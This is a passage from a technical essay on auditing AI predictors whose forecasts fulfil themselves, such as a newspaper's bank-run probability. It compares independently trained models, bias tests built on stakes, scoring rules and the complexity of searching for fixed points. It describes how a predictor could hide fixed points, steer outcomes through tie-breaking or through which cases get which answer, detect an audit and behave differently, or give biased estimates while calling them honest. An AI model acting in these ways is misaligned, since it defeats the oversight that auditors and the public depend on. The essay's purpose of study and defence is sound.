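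The proof uses two populations that are almost impossible to tell apart. In the first, the event's probability is always slightly above the announced figure, up to a ceiling near 1. In the second, it is slightly below, down to a floor near 0. If the difference from the announcement is 0.01, the only self-consistent answers are 0.99 in the first population and 0.01 in the second, although the two reaction functions are never more than 0.02 apart. Heitzig's rule has the same difficulty. From a baseline of 0.5, it gives an interval of 0.5 to 0.99 in the first population and 0.01 to 0.5 in the second, so a predictor whose estimate of f is off by two percentage points can report the wrong half of the range.

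## What does comparing independently trained predictors show?

A predictor whose estimate of f is off by two percentage points can miss two of the bank's fixed points, and the auditor can't detect the error from that predictor's record alone. The auditor can check for it by comparing the predictor with a second one, trained separately. The test has four steps.

1. Obtain several predictors that differ in random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data), in training data or in developer.
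2. Put the same hypothetical-announcement queries to each one in separate sessions, and build a list of fixed points from its answers.
3. Ask each one for the single probability it would announce.
4. Compare the lists, and then compare the choices.

Only one list of self-fulfilling forecasts is correct, because f is a fact about depositors. If one predictor's answers lead to 0.1 alone and another's lead to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, at least one of them is wrong about f, and the auditor can check the answers on which they differ. If the longer list is correct, a predictor can choose any of the three forecasts and be right, since each would come true if issued. If the choice is an accident of training, it should vary between predictors. If something systematic drives it, predictors should tend to choose in the same direction.

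### Eight matching answers

Suppose eight predictors all forecast a 0.1 probability that a bank will fail, when 0.9 would also have been self-fulfilling. If each had chosen by flipping a fair coin, the probability that the other seven all matched the first would be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that they didn't choose independently at random. It is much weaker evidence that they favour solvent banks, because honest predictors don't choose at random either and could also agree.

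Eight honest predictors may all reach 0.1 because each starts from a baseline estimate of 0.3 and revises it until it stops changing. They may instead have learned from the same records, in which few banks had runs, so that retraining ended at the same stable point. Or 0.1 may just be the obvious answer, since most banks survive. Even a loose shared tendency can often produce unanimous agreement. If each predictor independently picks 0.1 nine times in ten, all eight pick it 43% of the time.

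Language models are good at finding the obvious answer. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions with several acceptable answers, where the goal was to choose the same answer as others. Without communicating, the models often matched each other as well as people did. When simply told to pick an answer, the main group of models agreed with each other more than people did. With more reasoning, one model often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option on a randomly ordered list. On one set of questions, it leaned towards central options. So an auditor who lists the bank's fixed points in ascending order might get 0.1 from every predictor because it comes first, or 0.6 because it is in the middle.

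### How independent are separately trained models?

Older research on model multiplicity gave reason to hope that the test would work. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that many tasks allow a large number of equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about the same person. A related term, underspecification, means that the data and training procedure do not determine which of these models a developer will get.

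Changing the seed is the cleanest way to look for such differences. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that fine-tuning a language model with different seeds changed its predictions on individual test items. But *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. A new seed may therefore change little in a very large predictor. Direct evidence is hard to get because repeating the largest training runs is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, but its largest model had only 410 million parameters.

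A predictor from a different developer is only a partly independent check, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even across developers and architectures, so better predictors may be worse checks on each other.

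Software engineers once hoped that independently written programs would fail on different inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programs written by different language models also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs by twelve models in which a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as independent failures would have allowed.

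Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express the loss as an effective number of independent forecasters. For N forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In tests of small open models on common misconceptions, the correlation ρ was about 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Training on human preferences was a major cause of this correlation, raising it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model.

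The formula also shows how much it helps to average several estimates of f. Suppose each predictor's estimate shifts the bank's whole curve up or down by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The upper two fixed points disappear if the average estimate is more than about 0.022 too low.

| Predictors averaged | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Chance of losing both upper fixed points |
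|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.1% |

Nobody knows whether errors about depositors correlate as strongly as errors about misconceptions, but the table shows how quickly the benefit of extra predictors shrinks, which also makes the choice of predictors important. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts on 113 real questions, while Grok 4 and a specially trained model differed more. Excluding Grok 4 from the best team of five forecasts lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

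### Measuring too much agreement

Some published figures exaggerate how alike models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reported an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so all three models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two forecasters' figures scattered independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their errors on events that happen half the time would still have a correlation of 0.96. An auditor should therefore compare each predictor's f(p) with the others', or with a known curve in a simulation, without using single outcomes.

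Similarity between written answers needs the same care. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models open-ended questions and found an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models' responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded the main similarity threshold. The pairs from the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so sharing a question does not explain all of their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that when 15 models wrote 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river. Agreement of this kind does not show that the models have a stake in the answer.

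The amount of agreement one should expect between predictors depends on the analyst's assumptions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed 72 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Once they allowed some questions to be harder than others, much of the apparent correlation vanished, and some became slightly negative. They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however uniform, some sufficiently flexible statistical model of the questions makes the answers look independent. The result also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, because the analysis attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions, but the correlation reappeared when the comparison included other developers' models.

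In the bank example, the fair-coin assumption is the least flexible, and it makes eight matching answers look remarkable. An analyst who instead assumes that each bank has its own "obvious" answer can explain any amount of agreement. The agreement alone doesn't show which assumption is right.

### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor can avoid much of this dispute by changing the question or the training and watching whether the choice changes.

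The outcome swap used earlier to define one kind of neutrality also works as a test. The auditor asks for the probability that the bank survives. A predictor that announced a 0.1 probability of a run should now announce 0.9. If it announces 0.1 again, it is following the number rather than the outcome. Such habits are common. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that every model tested except Qwen 3 favoured "1" over "0" when choosing between them. The auditor also needs to swap the order of the options. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) presents two options in both orders to models that describe their choices as random, and counts how often the same option wins both times. If this happens half the time, the result is consistent with chance. If it never happens, the model is following position, and if it always happens, the model prefers one option.

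A predictor that started from a low baseline and one that favours solvency both pass the swap test. To tell them apart, developers can train four predictors on records from calm years and four on records from a crisis in which 70% of banks failed. If retraining explains the choice, the first four should settle at 0.1 and the others at 0.9. If all eight still forecast 0.1, the starting point doesn't explain the choice.

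The third change is to the stakes. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and an estimate below it to a bad one, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the note, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. Bias is then

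2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% of answers fell on the good side, for a score of about 0.8. For GPT-5.6, 58% did, for a score of 0.16. Claude models often revised an estimate until it crossed the threshold while describing it in their reasoning as honest, so asking a predictor about its motives is a poor substitute for the test.

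These questions weren't self-fulfilling, but the same design applies to ones that are. The auditor gives each predictor the bank's reaction function and says that the newspaper will donate to a good cause if the printed figure is above 0.5 and to a bad one otherwise, or the reverse. The donation doesn't affect depositors, so the fixed points stay the same.

| What leads to 0.1 | Asked about survival | Trained on a crisis | Stakes reversed |
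|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of giving low numbers | Still 0.1 | Still 0.1 | No change |
| The nearest stable point | 0.9 | A run probability of 0.9 | No change |
| A preference between outcomes | 0.9 | Still 0.1 | Changes if the new stakes outweigh the old |

If the auditor flips a coin to decide which answer the stakes favour, the auditor also gets the missing standard of comparison, which is how often answers would match the favoured side by chance. With eight predictors and five banks, the auditor makes a separate toss for each of the 40 questions. If the stakes have no influence, each answer would be the same whichever way the coin landed, so it matches the favoured side with probability one half. At least 30 of the 40 answers would then match in about one in 900 such tests. This holds however much the predictors have in common, so the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about their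 independence.

Detecting a small bias requires pooling many questions. A bias of 0.16 is two standard errors from zero only after about 160 answers, whereas a bias of 0.8 reaches that threshold after seven.

This test can miss a biased predictor if the stakes are poorly chosen. A predictor that cares more about solvent banks than about donations would announce 0.1 every time and match the favoured side in about half the cases, exactly like an honest one. To detect it, the auditor would have to find cases where a bank run is the better outcome, such as a run on a bank that exists to defraud its customers, without changing how depositors react. Betley and colleagues also found that telling models they were being evaluated reduced the bias on average, so a predictor that recognises the test may show less bias than usual.

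They also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with its stated preferences. Giving it a clock as a source of randomness reduced this only to 0.53, because it often decided how to interpret the time after reading it. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. An operator who wants a lottery between fixed points should therefore decide how each result maps to a choice before the draw, and run the draw outside the predictor.

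### Predictors that predict one another

Comparison works best if the predictors don't see each other's answers. The two newspapers with counterfactual oracles, for example, could agree only on a shared fixed point. Whether they reach one can depend on timing. If they take turns, they follow the same path as repeated revision and end at 0.1 or 0.9. If they start at 0.5 and 0.7 and revise simultaneously, they never agree, because each keeps reacting to the other's last figure. They eventually alternate between about 0.1 and 0.9.

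Rubi and Johannes point out that adding more oracles makes hiding any one answer less useful, because the other oracles' answers still influence events. They also describe how a single oracle could create the problem if it forecasts a world in which it doesn't exist. Because someone has just asked it an important question, it expects people in that world to build another oracle and ask that one. The second oracle would reason the same way about a third, and so on, until the answers passed back up the chain settle at a fixed point.

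Predictors also don't need any information about themselves to arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical predictor A, which drafts a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. A has information that an important person will consult predictor B, and that B is usually right. A story in which B makes a wrong forecast is therefore implausible, so A changes B's forecast, which changes the person's decision, which changes what B should have forecast. The revisions stop when B's forecast fulfils itself. The author concedes that the process might not reach such a forecast, though a good search for plausible stories would tend to. The author suggests asking a predictor what would happen if people ignored it and every other predictor, present or future.

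An auditor should likewise keep the predictors apart, remove other systems' forecasts from the material they read, and tell them to assume that no other forecast will appear. These steps can't undo what the predictors learned in training. If a new predictor's training data include years of an older one's published forecasts, the two may agree because the new one copied the older one.

### Scoring predictors against each other

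Competition can also change what predictors have reason to report. Hudson's joint scoring rule, discussed earlier as a remedy for lies about untested actions, subtracts the other predictors' average score from each predictor's own, so the scores always add up to zero.

In the hospital example, 20% of patients die with extra care and 90% die without it. Suppose the doctors consult two predictors and, for each action, believe the more hopeful forecast. One predictor falsely says that 95% would die with extra care, and the other honestly says 20%, so the doctors give the care. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.68 and the false one −0.445. After subtracting the other's score from each, the honest predictor gets 1.125 and the false one gets −1.125. If both give the same false forecast, both get zero, and either could do better by switching to the truth. A predictor can also lose by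 being too optimistic. If it claimed that only 5% would die without extra care, it would persuade the doctors to withhold the care and would then lose to an honest rival by 1.445.

Believing the most hopeful forecast lets one honest predictor overrule the others' pessimism. Averaging the forecasts works with two predictors for most ordinary kinds of preference, but with three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to shift the average enough. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule has this effect, so developers can't expect the incentive to arise by chance.

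In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train models that had already learned to influence decisions to stop doing so. Removing the reward for influence reduced the behaviour. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further, perhaps because the more accurate prediction gained whenever people took the action on which the two differed.

One can apply the rule to the bank by treating each possible announcement as an action. The doctors' method would then select the announcement that leads to the fewest runs, which is 0. That announcement leads to a run with probability 0.081, so it isn't self-consistent. The newspaper has to restrict itself to fixed points, and Hudson's theorems don't cover that restriction. One could let any single predictor put an announcement on the list. If a predictor tried to hide the fixed point at 0.1 by reporting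 f(0.1) as 0.2, one correct report from another predictor would then be enough to put 0.1 on the list. The first predictor would also lose 0.02 when the newspaper printed 0.1, though that is a small penalty for a predictor with a goal of its own.

The proofs assume that every predictor has learned the true probabilities. If one has better information than the others about what follows an announcement of 0.9, its expected score is higher than theirs whenever the newspaper prints 0.9, so it again has an incentive to favor one outcome. The other predictors' honest forecasts for 0.1 limit how far it can act on that incentive. In the experiments, small differences between predictions caused no dishonesty. The two uses of several predictors still conflict, because the comparison requires predictors that learned from different data and the proofs assume they all have the same information.

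Another of Hudson's rules always chooses an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, which gives predictors a strict incentive to be honest about every action. But even the slightest noise in the forecasts makes the choice more or less random. At the bank, that could mean printing 0.9 because two predictors disagreed about it in the third decimal place.

### What agreement and disagreement support

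Eight announcements of 0.1 are almost certain whether the predictors share a preference for solvency or a low baseline, so the agreement doesn't favor either explanation. Only the changes to records and stakes can provide evidence for one over the other.

An even split is better evidence about whether the predictors share a motive. If eight predictors each chose by flipping a fair coin, four would announce 0.1 and four would announce 0.9 in 27% of cases. If each favoured solvency strongly enough to announce 0.1 in 95% of cases, such a split would occur about once in 2,800. But predictors with different motives could also split evenly. When Betley and colleagues asked about the chance that the AI bubble would pop, Claude models gave lower figures if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than in other AI companies. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1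 Pro leaned slightly against Google, its own developer. Comparing models from different developers can reveal whether a model favours its own developer, but not a value that all the developers trained into their models.

If the predictors' lists differ, at least one predictor is wrong about f, but the reassurance from matching lists is limited by the effective number of predictors. The auditor should not settle a disagreement by majority vote. If seven predictors list only 0.1 and the eighth lists 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the seven may share the same small error, which removes the upper two points. The auditor should keep the longer list until further queries explain the difference.

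## When is such an audit feasible?

If an auditor finds that two predictors disagree about the fixed points, they have to ask more hypothetical-announcement queries. The number needed depends mostly on how many different answers the newspaper could have printed.

An audit is easiest when the forecast is a single probability, printed once, for a kind of event that has happened many times before. If the newspaper prints whole percentages, there are 101 possible forecasts. An auditor who asks eight predictors about each one in three wordings needs only 2,424 queries. The auditor can then check some of the answers against past outcomes at similar banks. The remaining difficulty is learning whether the predictor's f is the true one, since the queries take little computation.

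### How fast the number of answers grows

A forecast over several outcomes has to divide 100 percentage points among them, and the number of ways to do this rises steeply.

| Forecast | Possible answers in steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 101 |
| Three outcomes | 5,151 |
| Two linked yes-or-no questions | 10,201 |
| Five outcomes | About 4.6 million |
| Ten outcomes | About 4.3 trillion |
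| Ten linked yes-or-no questions | About 10²⁰ |

At a tenth of a cent per query, the full grid would cost about $4,600 for five outcomes and $4.3 billion for ten. Reporting a set doesn't avoid this growth. Heitzig's guaranteed limit on the number of steps is about two trillion for two probabilities at a precision of 0.01, and about 4 × 10²⁰ for four.

A grid is unusable for written answers, because a hundred words, each chosen from only a thousand, allow 10³⁰⁰ texts. An auditor also can't look for a change of sign between two texts and bisect, because texts have no midpoint. Nor is it obvious what self-consistency means for a text. An auditor could require that every claim still be true after people have read it, but a vague text passes that test easily. The auditor could instead check only the probabilities that the text implies, but readers also react to the wording.

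### What a cleverer search can save

Bisection works only for a single probability. With several, in the worst case, no method does much better than a grid. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, restate a theorem that Hirsch and co-authors proved in 1989. For d ≥ 3 probabilities, any algorithm needs at least

c × ((1/ε − 10) × L)^(d − 2)

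queries in the worst case to find one announcement that misses by at most ε. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between announced and resulting probabilities can change, and c is a fixed constant. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the formula gives 8,100c for four linked banks and about 4 × 10¹⁵ × c for ten.

An auditor can save something by letting early answers guide later queries. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) gives the cost when the auditor sends queries in k batches and sees all the answers to one batch before choosing the next. Up to a constant factor, it is

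(1/ε)^((d^(k+1) − d^k)/(d^k − 1))

For four linked banks and ε = 0.01, a fixed grid takes about 100 million queries. Using two batches reduces the total to about 2.5 million, and using three reduces it to 1.2 million, but no number of batches can bring it below a million.

Knowing the slopes of f, which a developer could compute from the predictor's weights, doesn't remove the problem either. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that even with the slopes and an acceptable miss of 1/12, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some positive power of d.

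These limits apply to anyone who learns about f only by querying it. An auditor who has the predictor's code could try to analyse it, which raises a problem related to the class PPAD. The standard PPAD problem is to find another end of a path in a network of one-way paths, given one end. The network is too large to write out, but a short program gives the neighbours of any point. Another end must exist, but nobody knows a general method for finding one quickly. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that for some constant ε > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find a point that a given function moves by at most ε. The function is given as an explicit arithmetic circuit, and there is a limit on how fast it can change. A fast method for finding such points would therefore also solve the path problem quickly.

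Anagnostides and colleagues show how little feedback makes the problem hard. Their measure ρ combines the strength of people's reactions with the shape of the loss function. For squared loss, it is the limit on how steeply the outcome can respond to the announcement. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the only fixed point by at most ρ, however many probabilities there are. Shrinking the distance a hundredfold then takes at most seven rounds at ρ = 0.5 and 152 at ρ = 0.97. If ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, or as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. A second self-consistent answer also becomes possible at about this point.

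These are all worst-case results, and depositors have no reason to behave in the ways that make the search hardest. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) examines whether small random changes to the hardest cases would make them tractable, as they do for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems that is fast in practice but very slow in the worst case. The possibility that hard cases are rare is less reassuring for an audit than for ordinary computation, because the auditor gets f from the predictor, which could hide a fixed point by giving answers chosen to make the search hard.

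### Why finding one answer is easier than finding all of them

The learning algorithm that Perdomo uses to find a valid mixture of forecasts is efficient. The forecaster makes n forecasts and sees the outcome of each before making the next. Before each forecast, the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It then uses bisection to find a forecast at which this sum is zero, and announces that forecast. The total error grows slowly whatever the outcomes are. At the end, the forecaster keeps the prediction rules from all n rounds and picks one at random for each new case.

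The guarantee covers a collection C of tests, each of which gives a weight c(x, p) to a case x and a forecast p. With probability 1 − δ, every test satisfies

|average of c(x, p) × (p − y)| ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

where y is the outcome and Regret(n) limits the total error that the algorithm can build up on any test. For 100 tests and δ = 0.05, a million outcomes bring the right-hand side down to about 0.02.

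Perdomo's theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results, because its outcomes are single numbers, the predictor may randomise, and its forecasts have to be right only on average over the chosen tests. The theorem is of limited use to an auditor because it supplies one valid predictor without settling which valid forecast to choose. At the bank, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and every random mixture of them would pass. The predictor it supplies may also be inaccurate. In Perdomo's example of a jump at 0.5, the valid mixture has a mean squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible there, while always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would have an error of 0.01.

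Finding every self-consistent forecast is harder than finding one, because each candidate has to be checked separately. Dang, Qi and Ye (2020), in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, give an example that can be adapted to forecasts. Suppose a newspaper prints whole percentages, and every forecast leads to a probability one point lower, except that 0 leads to 0. A second self-consistent forecast could be at any of the other 100 values without changing the result at the rest. The auditor must therefore query all 100 to rule out a second one, whereas finding a first by bisection takes about seven queries. Checking a random half of the 100 would find a second one only half the time.

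Having the code for f doesn't help in general. Dang and colleagues turn a logical formula into a reaction function with one obvious fixed point, plus another for every way of making the formula true. Ruling out a second fixed point then means proving that the formula can never be true, a problem with no known fast general method. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) uses the same idea for two-player games. The game always has one obvious equilibrium, and it has others only if the formula can be made true. Deciding whether a second equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard, and counting the equilibria is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true.

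Games matter here because a forecast about a group is often a forecast of what each member will do. In the model of *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024), such a forecast is self-fulfilling if and only if it describes a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing their action alone. The hidden equilibria in Conitzer and Sandholm's theorem involve players who randomise, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to these forecasts, but it suggests that listing the self-fulfilling ones could be very hard.

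### Structure that makes the search easier

The most useful property is monotonicity, meaning that a higher forecast never lowers the resulting probability. If f is monotone and an announcement of 1 leads to 0.946, then no announcement leads to more than 0.946, so there is no fixed point above 0.946. By the same argument, there is no fixed point between any announcement and the probability it leads to. The bank's curve is monotone apart from a negligible dip near 0. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it leads to brings it down to 0.9 when starting from 1, and up to 0.1 when starting from 0. The steering range is therefore 0.8, which the auditor can work out without finding the third fixed point at 0.6. With 41 well-placed queries, the auditor can rule out every fixed point more than 0.02 away from the three known ones, without knowing how fast f can change.

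The saving is much greater for linked questions. Suppose ten banks each get a forecast in whole percentages, and a higher forecast for one bank never makes a run less likely at any of them. The auditor starts by asking what follows if all ten forecasts are 100%. If the resulting probability is lower at some bank, no self-consistent forecast for that bank can be as high as 100%, so the auditor lowers it by one point and asks again. According to Dang and colleagues, the number of steps is at most the sum of the banks' ranges, here about 1,000 instead of the 10²⁰ needed to check every combination. Starting at 0% and raising the forecasts in the same way finds the lowest self-consistent forecast. The highest and lowest forecasts together give every bank's steering range.

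Monotonicity helps less when each forecast can take many values. With N possible values for each of d forecasts, an algorithm by Dang and colleagues finds a fixed point in at most on the order of (log N)^d queries. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, 2019) proves that two forecasts require about (log N)² queries, and that finding the highest or lowest fixed point is harder than finding an arbitrary one. *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (2026) proves that no single power of log N is enough for every d.

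A small menu of allowed answers is enough for a single question, and it is probably the only practical way to audit written answers. If the operator limits the system to 20 prepared statements, the auditor needs only 20 queries. For linked questions, however, the auditor needs both a small menu and monotone reactions. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) shows that when many players interact, deciding whether a second equilibrium exists is NP-hard even if each player has only two actions and directly affects only a few others.

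Reactions are monotone if, for example, a high forecast for one bank frightens depositors everywhere, but not if it makes them move their money to another bank, because that bank then becomes safer.

An audit is most feasible when reactions to the forecast are weak, because there is then only one self-fulfilling forecast to find. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the possibility of ensuring that only one safe fixed point exists. A newspaper could do this by sending its forecast to fewer readers. Anagnostides and colleagues warn against forcing the same result with a heavier training penalty, because the penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

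### A series of choices that each look neutral

Suppose a newspaper prints a weekly risk forecast for one bank, and each week two figures, 0.02 apart, would both come true. The figure it prints becomes the lower option the next week. If the first week's options are 0.10 and 0.12, always printing the lower figure keeps the risk at 0.10, while always printing the higher one raises it to 0.50 by week 20. An auditor who looked at any single week would find a steering range of 0.02 and might reasonably skip the rest of the audit. A deployment layer that breaks ties by rounding up would cause the same rise without any motive.

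A predictor can also steer outcomes by choosing which cases get which answer. Suppose it announces a 0.9 chance of failure at 500 banks and a 0.1 chance at 500 others just like them. All the forecasts prove accurate, and the totals look like an equal lottery. But if the 40 banks that compete with one particular bank all got 0.9, that bank loses most of its competition. A fair lottery would produce this result about once in a trillion times. With only ten competitors, it would happen once in 1,024 times, so an auditor who checked a thousand such groups would expect to find about one by chance. The auditor therefore has to write down which groups to check before seeing the answers.

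For these reasons the audit has to cover the predictor's joint policy, meaning the answer it would give in every situation it might face. That is far larger than a list of fixed points. Ten unrelated banks with three fixed points each have 59,049 self-consistent combinations. If the ten forecasts come one after another and each may depend on earlier outcomes, there are 1,023 situations to cover and about 10⁴⁸⁸ possible policies.

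An audit is far easier when the selection rule is written down, because the rule specifies how the predictor chooses. The auditor can read it once and then simulate many sequences of events to see where it leads. When the choice happens inside a trained model, the auditor can only sample its choices. The auditor needs about 100 choices to detect, at two standard errors, that a predictor picks the higher of two figures 60% of the time instead of half the time.

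Asking the model for its policy would be quicker but unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about capable AI agents in general, rather than themselves, did just as well, at 0.28.

Safety arguments for predictors often assume that this problem doesn't arise. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a predictor makes each answer as accurate as possible and never chooses an early answer to make later ones easier. Bengio and colleagues require a predictor with no memory between queries, which makes coordination harder but doesn't prevent either kind of steering described here. A predictor doesn't need memory to always choose the higher figure or to recognise a competitor's name. Their safety guarantee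 also covers only one predictor at a time, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact.

### When the audit changes the answer

An audit can also change the reactions it measures. Suppose depositors pay attention to the newspaper 90% of the time. The bank then has only one self-consistent forecast, about 0.13, and the auditor correctly reports that the predictor had no choice to make. If depositors read this report and start paying full attention to the newspaper, the self-consistent forecasts become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so publishing the result has made it false.

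The auditor can treat the published audit as part of the announcement and ask the predictor how people would react to the figure if they also knew the audit's result. The auditor then looks for a result that stays true once published, which is a second fixed-point problem. Repeating the measurement after publication is simpler, but by then the newspaper has printed forecasts under the new conditions. A confidential audit avoids changing how people react but gives readers no reason to trust the forecast.

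The predictor may also react to the audit. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that AI systems can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A hundred questions about the same bank that differ only in one number are easy to recognise as a test. The best protection is probably to make such questions routine, by having the deployment layer run the full set before every release. The auditor can then study the records, and the predictor has no separate test to recognise.

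One-off events are difficult for a different reason. The auditor can list the fixed points for a forecast of war between two particular countries as easily as for a bank run, but has no series of similar wars to check f against. Even for common events, locating the fixed points from outcomes can take thousands of cases. For a one-off event, the auditor can only check the predictor's answers against each other and against other predictors' answers, and errors that all the predictors share will pass both checks.

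Some questions, like the random walk discussed earlier, have a continuous range of self-consistent answers. An auditor can record the range as an interval, but a tiny error in f can make only one end of it look self-consistent. With many questions, there may be many separate ranges, and Conitzer and Sandholm prove that counting connected sets of equilibria is also #P-hard.

### No audit of a trained model so far

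A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published audit of how a trained predictor chooses among self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig works through an example whose reaction function he wrote himself, and Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for a system but do not present a finished one. Other researchers have tested parts of the procedure, such as whether forecasts are coherent or whether the stakes bias an estimate, but they used questions where the answer did not affect the outcome.

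A first audit could use a simulated bank. Printing each of the 101 percentages for 10,000 simulated banks would take about a million runs and estimate every value of f with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The auditor could then compare a trained predictor's list, and its choice, with the known answer. For real questions, feasibility depends on the type of question and the method.

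| Type of question | List every answer | Fix a rule in advance | Compare predictors | Measure the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability, many similar events | Yes, with about 100 queries | Yes | Yes | Yes, where random announcements are acceptable |
| One probability, one-off event | Yes, but no outcomes to check f | Yes | Yes, as one of the few checks on f | Only by asking the predictor |
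| Five outcomes, many similar events | Costly, with millions of queries | Yes | Yes | For a few announcements only |
| Many linked questions, monotone reactions, small menu | Highest and lowest answers only | Yes, with simulated sequences | Yes, over whole sequences | Partly, by randomising whole groups |
| Many linked questions without that structure | No, except in small cases | Yes, but the list it chooses from may be incomplete | By sampling only | Rarely |
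| Long written answer about a unique event | No, unless the operator sets a short menu | Only with a menu | Loosely, on the probabilities the text implies | No |
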